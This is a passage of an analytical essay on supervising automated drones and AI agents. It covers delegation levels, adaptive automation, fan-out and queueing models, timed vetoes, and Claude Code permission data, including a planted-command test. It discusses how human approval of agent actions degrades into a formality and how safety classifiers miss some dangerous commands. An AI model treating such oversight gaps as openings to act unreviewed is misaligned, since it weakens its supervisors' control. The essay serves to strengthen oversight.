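*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) starts from how a manager hands work to an employee. An employee told "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" has more autonomy than one who is also told which website to use and to book a car and a hotel. She has even more if nobody checks her bookings, or if she may spend $5,000 instead of $100. Miller therefore describes delegation by how broad the task is, how much authority comes with it, and what resources it covers.

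Miller lists seven degrees of authority. With full authority, the subordinate need not report to the supervisor. Below that, she may have to inform the supervisor of what she does, accept being overridden, or wait for approval. At the lower end, she may only recommend plans, or only comment on the supervisor's plans, and at the last degree she has no authority. The override level is management by exception, and Miller adds that the two sides might agree on a delay before the subordinate acts. He warns that a person may be unable to step in quickly enough, and his scheme leaves the supervisor to manage that problem.

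The supervisor can give the computer a broad order, such as to photograph a target, and set a different level of authority for each part of the task. The computer might need approval to launch a drone, have full authority to fly it there, and only recommend how to take the picture. Authority can also depend on the resource, so the computer might use a company's drone freely but need approval to borrow the battalion's. Standing policy can also limit the computer's authority. Under the rules of engagement that Miller describes, a person must always approve the release of a weapon, however much of the mission the computer is running.

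An advance limit, such as a minimum height over a village, needs no veto window, because it rules out the action before the computer can propose it. The supervisor can think about the limit when she has time, but it may become outdated during the mission, as the commander's authorisation did when families stopped beside the radar.

Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, tested one form of delegation with six pairs of young men who shared a pool of simulated drones. The participants played video games for at least ten hours a week and had no military or flying experience. They searched for important targets, identified vehicles and answered chat messages. They worked by hand, with tools for managing the cameras, or with "plays", short commands that each started a series of flight and camera tasks. Plays gave the highest accuracy and the best overall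 score. The experiment is good evidence that delegation can help busy operators, but it did not compare plays with a timed veto. Plays also automated more of the work, so the benefit may not have come from setting goals in advance.

### Who changes the mode

A mode is adaptable if the person changes it and adaptive if the machine does. PACT allows both. A pilot can change a level in flight by voice, touch screen or buttons on the controls, and the computer can change it under rules she accepted beforehand.

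*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises several years of experiments on such changes at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Participants supervised simulated drones, and one of their tasks was to analyse images. In the first adaptive experiment, the computer automated more of the image task when a participant's performance on five kinds of task got worse, and less when it was good. Participants did better on the image task and on other tasks than with a fixed level of automation, and they preferred the adaptive version.

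However, the level rose more often than it fell. Participants tended to perform well at a high level because the computer was doing more of the work, so the level seldom fell again and they tended to stay where complacency was most likely. The laboratory then made it easier for the level to fall than to rise. This helped keep participants at lower levels, and they were still faster and more accurate on the image task than with a fixed level.

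Any change of level may help by keeping people alert. *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) tested this by tying the changes to performance in one group and to elapsed time in another. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups. With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the performance-based group also had more changes of level. Still, designers cannot yet assume that changing the level in response to an operator's performance works better than changing it on a timer.

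When participants set the level themselves, they were slightly better at noticing changes on the display than under adaptive control, but slightly slower with the images. Ruff and Calhoun point out that managing the level is itself work. Highly extraverted participants chose the highest level, at which the computer acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones chose a level that required their consent. Ruff and Calhoun call this correlation very strong. If it also held for weapons operators, whether a machine fired by default could depend on who was on shift, unless the organisation limited which levels operators could choose.

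### Mixed levels and mode errors

In another series of experiments at the same laboratory, participants assigned new imaging jobs to drones and then rerouted the drones to carry them out. Each task had a low level of automation, in which participants made more selections manually, and a high level, in which the computer did many of the steps. Participants finished both tasks faster when the two levels were similar than when one was high and the other low.

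Those participants reported a fairly low workload, so the laboratory ran a second experiment with more frequent and harder tasks. Participants again performed better on several tasks when the levels were similar, and Ruff and Calhoun report evidence of mode errors, in which a person acts on a false belief about how the automation is set. For example, an operator who has just confirmed an assignment might wait for a request to confirm the route when the drone has already turned. By Hawley's account, the officer who readied Patriot launchers while the batteries were in automatic mode made this kind of error.

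Ruff and Calhoun give the direction of these effects but not their size. They infer that people kept better track of the mode partly from the participants' better performance, which could have other causes. Setting every task to a high level would make the levels match, but high automation also caused problems. Participants missed a routing error that came after a run of correct routes. It is also unclear when two different tasks count as having the same level, which Ruff and Calhoun leave to further research.

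Finer grading matches authority to risk more closely, but it gives the operator more settings to keep track of. If she has a 98 per cent chance of knowing any one setting, and the chances are independent, she has a 92 per cent chance of knowing all four in the drone table. With twenty actions, the chance of knowing every setting falls to 67 per cent.

The first few distinctions probably bring most of the benefit. Suppose that in an hour the drones propose 60 moves, 30 camera targets, 8 bursts of jamming and 2 shots. If everything needs approval, the operator gets 100 requests. If only jamming and firing need it, she gets 10. Dividing the moves into three grades of risk would not reduce that number further, and would give her two more settings to remember. Displays can reduce how much she has to remember if each announcement includes the default, such as "will jam in 5 seconds unless you cancel".

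### Permission modes for AI agents

Designers of AI agents face the same choices. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that users should be able to limit an agent's tools, resources and scope of task without specifying every action, as people already do when planning drone missions. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, list five authority modes for AI agents that control robots:

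- **Approval-required:** a person confirms the action before it starts.
- **Approval-on-escalation:** a person confirms only high-risk actions.
- **Interrupt-enabled:** a person can pause or stop the robot at any time.
- **Takeover-enabled:** a person can assume direct control.
- **Review-only:** a person inspects what happened afterwards.

None of these is a timed veto. The interrupt mode comes closest, but the robot starts without waiting, so a person can stop only what is left of the action. The rules also change with the surroundings. In one example, a robot fetching an object from a shared workspace must grip with less force and move more slowly than usual, and it pauses when someone comes near.

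In simulation, the system blocked about 96 per cent of unauthorised actions but detected only 61 per cent of violations that arose during an action. The second figure mostly reflects an assumption, because Qin and colleagues set the simulated detectors' average sensitivity at 60 per cent. Simulated trials also cannot show how well people would use the five modes.

#### What users approve and interrupt

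Anthropic has published data on real users of Claude Code, its AI agent that writes and runs software. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when the program asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives later figures and announces that auto mode will be the default for many users from August. In this mode, a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those it rates as dangerous. The rest run immediately, so the user has no veto window, although she can interrupt the work.

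| What users did | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | – | 97% of prompts |
| Rejected a plan | – | 39% of plans |
| Let all actions run without approval | About 20% of sessions for newer users, over 40% for the most experienced | 25% of sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks |
| Interrupted the agent | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | – |

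An approval rate of 97 per cent is equally consistent with a careful user who refuses exactly the 3 per cent of commands that are dangerous and a user who refuses 3 per cent at random. The higher rejection rate for plans may mean that people read them more closely, but users may also reject a sound plan because they want the work done another way.

Anthropic plausibly interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a shift from checking each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. But users who approve every command can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. Claude, the AI model behind the product, classified the reasons for interrupting. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). The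 rise in interruptions therefore does not show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people approve an agent's proposals as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its official setting allows. To check whether people are really reviewing the proposals, it recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject proposals, and testing reviewers with planted errors.

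#### A planted command

Anthropic reports a test with 1,053 paid testers in which one permission prompt, partway through each session, changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. If testers approved safe commands as often as ordinary users approve prompts, they were only about 1.1 times as likely to approve a safe command as the dangerous one, so their approval was little more than a formality.

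The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic used the results to support its new default, under which the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still lets 11 per cent through. Anthropic's article does not include the rate at which the classifier blocks safe commands.

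Combining human review with the classifier would have helped very little. People refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed (about 5 per cent), which would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. They refused about 15 per cent of the dangerous commands it blocked, so the ones it missed were also harder for people to recognise.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can make no progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This adaptive change of mode gives the user control over each command just after the agent has repeatedly attempted actions the classifier rated as dangerous. The blocks may make her more alert, but she may not have been following the individual commands until then.

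## Limits on the supervisor's workload

A veto window that is long enough for one action may be too short when several arrive together. The supervisor in the earlier illustration, whose median judging time is twenty seconds, finishes 97 per cent of single reviews within a minute. Suppose four drones announce actions at the same moment, each with a sixty-second countdown, and she reviews them in turn at her usual pace. Her chance of finishing in time falls from 97 per cent for the first action to roughly 77 per cent for the second, 38 per cent for the third and 10 per cent for the fourth, because the later countdowns run while she reviews the earlier actions.

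### Utilization and fan-out

Utilization is the share of time a supervisor spends on tasks that require attention. If she spends 24 minutes of an hour reviewing announcements and the rest watching a quiet screen, her utilization is 40 per cent.

Fan-out is the number of similar vehicles that one person can manage. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual formula:

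**fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1**

The neglect time, *NT*, is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The interaction time, *IT*, is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. If each drone can run for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can handle five drones, a fan-out of five, because she finishes with the fifth just as the first needs attention again.

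Each of those drones takes a fifth of her time, so at a fan-out of five her utilization is 100 per cent. Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies, including Cummings and Guerlain's 2007 experiment on Tomahawk missiles, in which operators performed significantly worse once their utilization passed 70 per cent. Under that limit, she could manage only three of the five drones.

The formula also gives a higher fan-out when interactions are shorter, but Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, point out that shorter interactions are not always more efficient. A drone that needs a 24-second veto review after every 216 seconds of flight gives a fan-out of 10. If the supervisor dismisses the announcements in two seconds without reading them, the fan-out rises to 109, even though she is no longer supervising. A claim about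 how many vehicles one person can manage is therefore of little use without a measure of how well that person catches mistakes.

### The queue of announcements

Engineers can treat the supervisor as the server in a queue, like a cashier with a line of customers. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes interfaces built around explicit tasks, so that designers can track how work flows through the system. If announcements arrive at random and one person reviews them in order, the mean wait before she starts on one is:

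**mean wait = λE[*S*²] / (2(1 − ρ))**

Here λ is the number of announcements per second, *S* is the time a review takes, E[*S*²] is the average of its square, and ρ is utilization, which equals λ times the mean review time. The square appears because a new announcement is more likely to arrive during a long review than a short one, and then has longer to wait.

With a median review of 20 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.6, the mean review takes about 24 seconds and E[*S*²] is about 822. These inputs are illustrative, as before. They give:

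| Announcements per hour | Utilization | Mean wait before review | Mean time until she finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | 4 s | 28 s |
| 60 | 40% | 11 s | 35 s |
| 90 | 60% | 26 s | 50 s |
| 105 | 70% | 40 s | 64 s |
| 120 | 80% | 68 s | 92 s |
| 135 | 90% | 151 s | 175 s |

Doubling the rate of announcements from 60 to 120 an hour doubles the supervisor's utilization but makes the mean wait six times as long. At 105 an hour she reaches the 70 per cent limit, and the average time between an announcement's arrival and her finishing with it is already more than a minute. If a designer followed the best-known rule in the field by keeping utilization below 70 per cent, and set a sixty-second window, her veto would still often come too late.

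The formula assumes that announcements arrive independently. Real ones probably bunch together, because several drones that meet the same storm will all propose detours, and bunching makes waits longer. The formula also assumes that the supervisor has no other duties, notices each announcement as soon as she is free, and does not work faster when more announcements are waiting.

Most importantly, it assumes that actions wait for her, as they do in some systems. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes software built from AI agents with human checkpoints, where execution pauses until a person gives permission or other input. But under a timed veto, an action leaves the queue when its countdown ends, whether or not she has looked at it. Her queue is then shorter than the table suggests because some actions have gone ahead unseen or half read. She can review about 150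 announcements an hour if she never stops. If 200 arrive, at least a quarter go without a full review, however long the window is.

### Waiting times and capacity

Cummings and Mitchell's main criticism of the fan-out formula is that it leaves out waiting. They add a term for it, *WT*:

**fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1**

If each of the drones in the first example also waits a minute for attention, the fan-out falls from five to three. The added term covers the time a vehicle waits while the operator helps another one, and the time it waits because she has not realised that it needs her. The interaction time already included the time she then spends working out and sending a solution.

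They measured these delays in the four-drone experiment described earlier. On average, they recorded 35 seconds of waiting in queues, 82 seconds while participants dealt with a problem, and 264 seconds while participants had not noticed one. Including these delays cut the predicted capacity on the busier mission by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the decision aid. The management-by-exception group had the smallest cut.

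Adding waiting time to the denominator can only lower the result, so the useful finding is the size of the delays. Failures to notice problems caused more than seven times as much waiting as queues did, so the queue table above covers the smaller part of the delay. In the veto group, the machine armed and fired by itself, but the drones still waited for people to notice other problems.

The group whose timeline suggested which deadlines to postpone performed poorly. The tool was meant to reduce workload but increased it. Participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and long queues built up late in the mission.

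The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the experiment was small and Cummings and Mitchell describe the model as an upper limit rather than an accurate prediction. Waits would presumably be shorter with two drones and longer with eight, so a capacity calculated from the waits with four may be wrong for any other number of drones.

### From twelve missiles to a hundred robots

Estimates of how many vehicles one person can manage vary widely. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) reviewed the experiments up to that time in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. One study found that an operator could manage up to twelve Tomahawk missiles in flight. For armed drones on a mission against air defences, the estimate was about five. Another group suggested eight for small munitions that search an area and divide the targets among themselves.

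The Tomahawk figure is high because the missiles flew and navigated by themselves, leaving the operator only decisions about the mission. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues say they cannot properly compare the studies, since each defined "control" differently and automated different parts of the job. They also cite a team that tested four, six and eight armed drones under management by consent. The team warned that operators had got used to automatically accepting the usually correct proposals, and that the drones attacked more non-targets at higher levels of automation. The final design limited each operator to four drones.

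Porat and colleagues found a similar gap between monitoring and controlling in a study of five experienced Israeli drone operators. At first, each operator checked the readings from five aircraft against a paper checklist. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, so a full round would have taken about 25 minutes. With a better display and moderate automation, one person could monitor the health of up to 15 aircraft, but could direct the mission and cameras for at most three. Deciding whether to veto is closer to directing than to monitoring health, because the supervisor has to understand what the aircraft is about to do and why.

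#### One commander and a swarm

The largest number of robots under one supervisor comes from a field exercise at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer with an emphatic yes. Two trained commanders took shifts supervising a swarm of ground robots and small drones, which searched a mock town for printed tags representing civilians, enemies and explosives. Each commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table.

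An algorithm estimated the commanders' workload, largely from sensor measurements of their speech, movement and other activity. It classed them as overloaded in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates, or about two minutes in an hour. The overload probably did not occur at random, and if it came when robots were failing or finding enemies, the commander was overloaded when a veto was most likely to matter.

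The commanders loaded a mission plan made beforehand, or ordered a tactic such as surveying a building, and the software chose the robots. They did not review each robot's next action, and robots that found an enemy tag could act against it without asking permission. In an account published by Oregon State University, Adams compared the job to that of an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments. The exercise is good evidence that one trained person can direct a hundred robots by setting goals in advance, but it provides almost no evidence about vetoing their actions one at a time. If each robot had announced two actions an hour, the commander would have had 200 an hour to review, more than the supervisor in the queue example could manage without a break.

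#### Results from 2026

Recent experiments have studied the effects of changing the load. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. But after small decreases, participants tended to rate their workload as high as before, or higher than they otherwise would have at that swarm size, as if the earlier effort had not worn off. When the number changed by eight or more, accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. The effects are modest, the task was very artificial, and a computer could easily report a missing drone. Still, the results suggest that a supervisor copes worse with a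 sudden burst of work than one would expect from her average workload. Hunt and colleagues also consider it impractical to name one swarm size that people can manage, since the limit depends on the task, the interface and what the robots do.

Some announcements also take more effort to review than others. In a swarm experiment reported in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), operators' heart rate and skin conductance rose together when something they needed was unavailable and they had to send robots to look for an alternative. The readings stayed fairly stable during tasks that the robots could start at once. Heart rate is only a rough sign of effort, but harder reviews may take longer, which would lengthen the queue. If problems make each review take 50 per cent longer, a supervisor who still receives 90 announcements an hour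 goes from 60 to 90 per cent utilization, and the mean wait rises from 26 seconds to nearly four minutes.

### Prompts that come too often or too seldom

Frequent replanning by a machine can create much of the supervisor's workload. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) compared three rates at which a computer prompted operators to consider new plans for a simulated team of unmanned vehicles. They found that rapid replanning could raise workload so much that the system performed worse. Some operators ignored the prompts and often requested new plans on their own schedule, which added to their work and worsened the vehicles' performance.

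The prompts in that research came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and performance was best at 45, according to Hart's (2010) MIT master's thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*. Spacing out the prompts therefore helped only up to a point. The missions lasted ten minutes and involved finding moving targets, so a two-minute-old plan may have been out of date.

Hart then tested the other extreme, a very low workload. Thirty people each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours. They worked three at a time in a mock control room with snacks, magazines and internet access. The vehicles moved at a tenth of their earlier speed, only one hidden target appeared each hour, and the computer prompted for a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The compulsory work took less than 2 per cent of participants' time on average, but they invented extra tasks and were busy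 for about 11 per cent of the time, regardless of how often the computer prompted them.

Video recordings showed that participants gave the mission their full attention for only 34 per cent of the session. They were distracted for 44 per cent and doing something else while facing the screen for the other 22 per cent. The share of time they were fully attentive fell during the first three hours and then levelled off. Participants knew they were on camera and could win a $250 gift card, so supervisors on an ordinary night shift might do worse.

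Their performance did not collapse, however, and the long missions produced both the best and the worst scores when compared with the ten-minute missions. More than a third of the participants destroyed both hostile targets, while five destroyed neither. The top scorer gave the mission her full attention 75 per cent of the time. The second-best scorer spent much of the session arguing about politics with another participant, but turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour. Across all thirty participants, those who paid more attention tended to score better, though the relationship was only marginally significant (p = 0.056).

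Inattention should do more harm when the veto window is short. In Hart's study, looking away for a minute delayed finding the target by a minute, and no weapon fired without the participant's approval. Under management by exception, a thirty-second countdown could start and finish between two of the runner-up's looks. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), a review, concludes from several studies that both very low and very high workload can make people perform worse. Hart's results fit that conclusion for attention but not clearly for performance, and they do not establish how much work a supervisor needs to stay alert.

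### Keeping the load within limits

#### Capping the rate

The simplest protection is to limit how many announcements the machine may make. If reviews take 24 seconds on average, the 70 per cent limit on utilization allows 105 announcements an hour when the supervisor does nothing else. If planning and radio calls already take 30 per cent of her time, only 40 per cent is left for reviews, which allows 60 an hour.

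An hourly cap needs a limit over shorter periods as well, because a machine could stay within a cap of 60 announcements an hour by making them all in one minute. If the machine makes one announcement a minute instead of 60 an hour at random, the mean wait inside the veto window falls from 11 seconds to less than one. Some proposals must then wait their turn before the machine announces them, but that wait doesn't use up the countdown.

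A cap on announcements works only if the machine cannot bundle ten actions into a single announcement. The cap must also leave the supervisor with something to do. Hart suggests that automation could return tasks to people in quiet periods, which seems better than adding announcements that need no thought.

#### Slowing down when a queue forms

A fixed cap relies on the average review time, which goes up when things go wrong. A machine that counts unanswered announcements can react to the supervisor's actual backlog. If five are waiting and new ones keep coming at 120 an hour, she needs about ten minutes on average to clear the queue. If the machine slows to 60 an hour, she needs a little over three minutes, and if it stops altogether, two. The countdown for each action could also start only when she has finished with the one before it. That makes the actions wait, as the queue formula assumes.

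Designers would have to decide in advance which actions can wait, using the same comparison of consequences they use to decide what the machine does when nobody responds.

The order of review also matters. At 120 announcements an hour, the mean wait is 68 seconds if the supervisor reviews them in the order they arrive. If one in ten could do serious harm and the display always puts those first, their mean wait drops to 15 seconds, while the mean wait for the rest rises only to 74. This depends on the machine identifying which of its actions are dangerous, which it will do more reliably from the type of action, such as firing, than from its own estimate of the target.

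#### Adding reviewers

At 120 announcements an hour, adding a second supervisor who shares the same queue cuts the mean wait from 68 seconds to about 3. If the two instead split the drones evenly and keep separate queues, the mean wait is 11 seconds, because one may be idle while announcements pile up for the other.

Real teams lose some of that advantage because their members have to talk to each other. Porat and colleagues found that teams generally did better than one operator with the same number of vehicles, but that a single operator seemed to do better when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped. In those cases, team members spent effort on coordination that one person did not need. Adding reviewers also leaves each with less work, which brings back the boredom of Hart's control room. Sharing a queue shortens delays but does not correct a faulty picture that both reviewers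 see.

#### Testing with planted errors

All of these calculations assume how fast and how accurately the supervisor works, so an organisation needs to measure both under normal conditions. It can do this with the planted errors described earlier if it also records how long each review took and how many other announcements were waiting. These records are most useful for comparing quiet and busy periods. If the supervisor cancels 80 per cent of planted errors when nothing else is waiting but only 30 per cent when four other announcements are waiting, the cap is too high, even if her utilization never reaches 70 per cent.

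A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a supervisor's catch rate. A supervisor who catches 16 of 20 might have a true rate anywhere between about 56 and 94 per cent. Catching 80 of 100 narrows the range to between about 71 and 87 per cent. At 60 announcements an hour, a supervisor receives 360 in a six-hour shift. If one in a hundred contains a planted error, it takes about 28 shifts to collect 100 results from one person. A team of ten could do it in three shifts, but nobody could tell from the pooled figure if one member was catching almost nothing.

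The test should also cover the end of a shift, because people in Anthropic's test refused the planted command much less often late in a session. The number of announcements a person has already answered may therefore matter as much as the number waiting, so a cap might need to cover the whole shift.

### The speed objection

A commander might object that caps give the advantage to an opponent who does without them. If only one side's machines pause for a human reviewer, that side may lose its aircraft before the reviewer has finished reading. The opponent could also exploit the caps by sending up cheap decoys to fill the supervisor's queue, making the machine slow down in the middle of an attack.

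The objection to a cap holds for missile defence, because a cap would mean not firing at some incoming missiles. But removing the cap adds speed by letting more actions through unreviewed. If the system announces 200 shots an hour to a supervisor who can review 150, a timed veto lets it fire many of them without human judgement. The commander would do better to authorise automatic fire openly, for a limited area and time, and keep the supervisor for actions that can wait. The decoys would then have less effect, because self-defence would not depend on the review queue.

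The objection is weaker for other actions. In the earlier drone patrol example, only 10 of 100 proposals an hour needed approval, so the drones could carry out the other 90 at full speed. A thirty-second delay also rarely matters for a strike on a parked truck. The replanning study gives some reason to doubt that faster is always better, because operators who replanned rapidly made their own side perform worse. But that simulation had no opponent who gained from the delay, so it cannot show how much harm a cap would do in a real fight.

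Decoys are also a danger without a cap. An opponent who floods the supervisor with false targets can make her miss the one announcement in which her own machine has mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy. She then loses her veto, possibly without knowing it, whereas with a cap the decoys make her side lose time.
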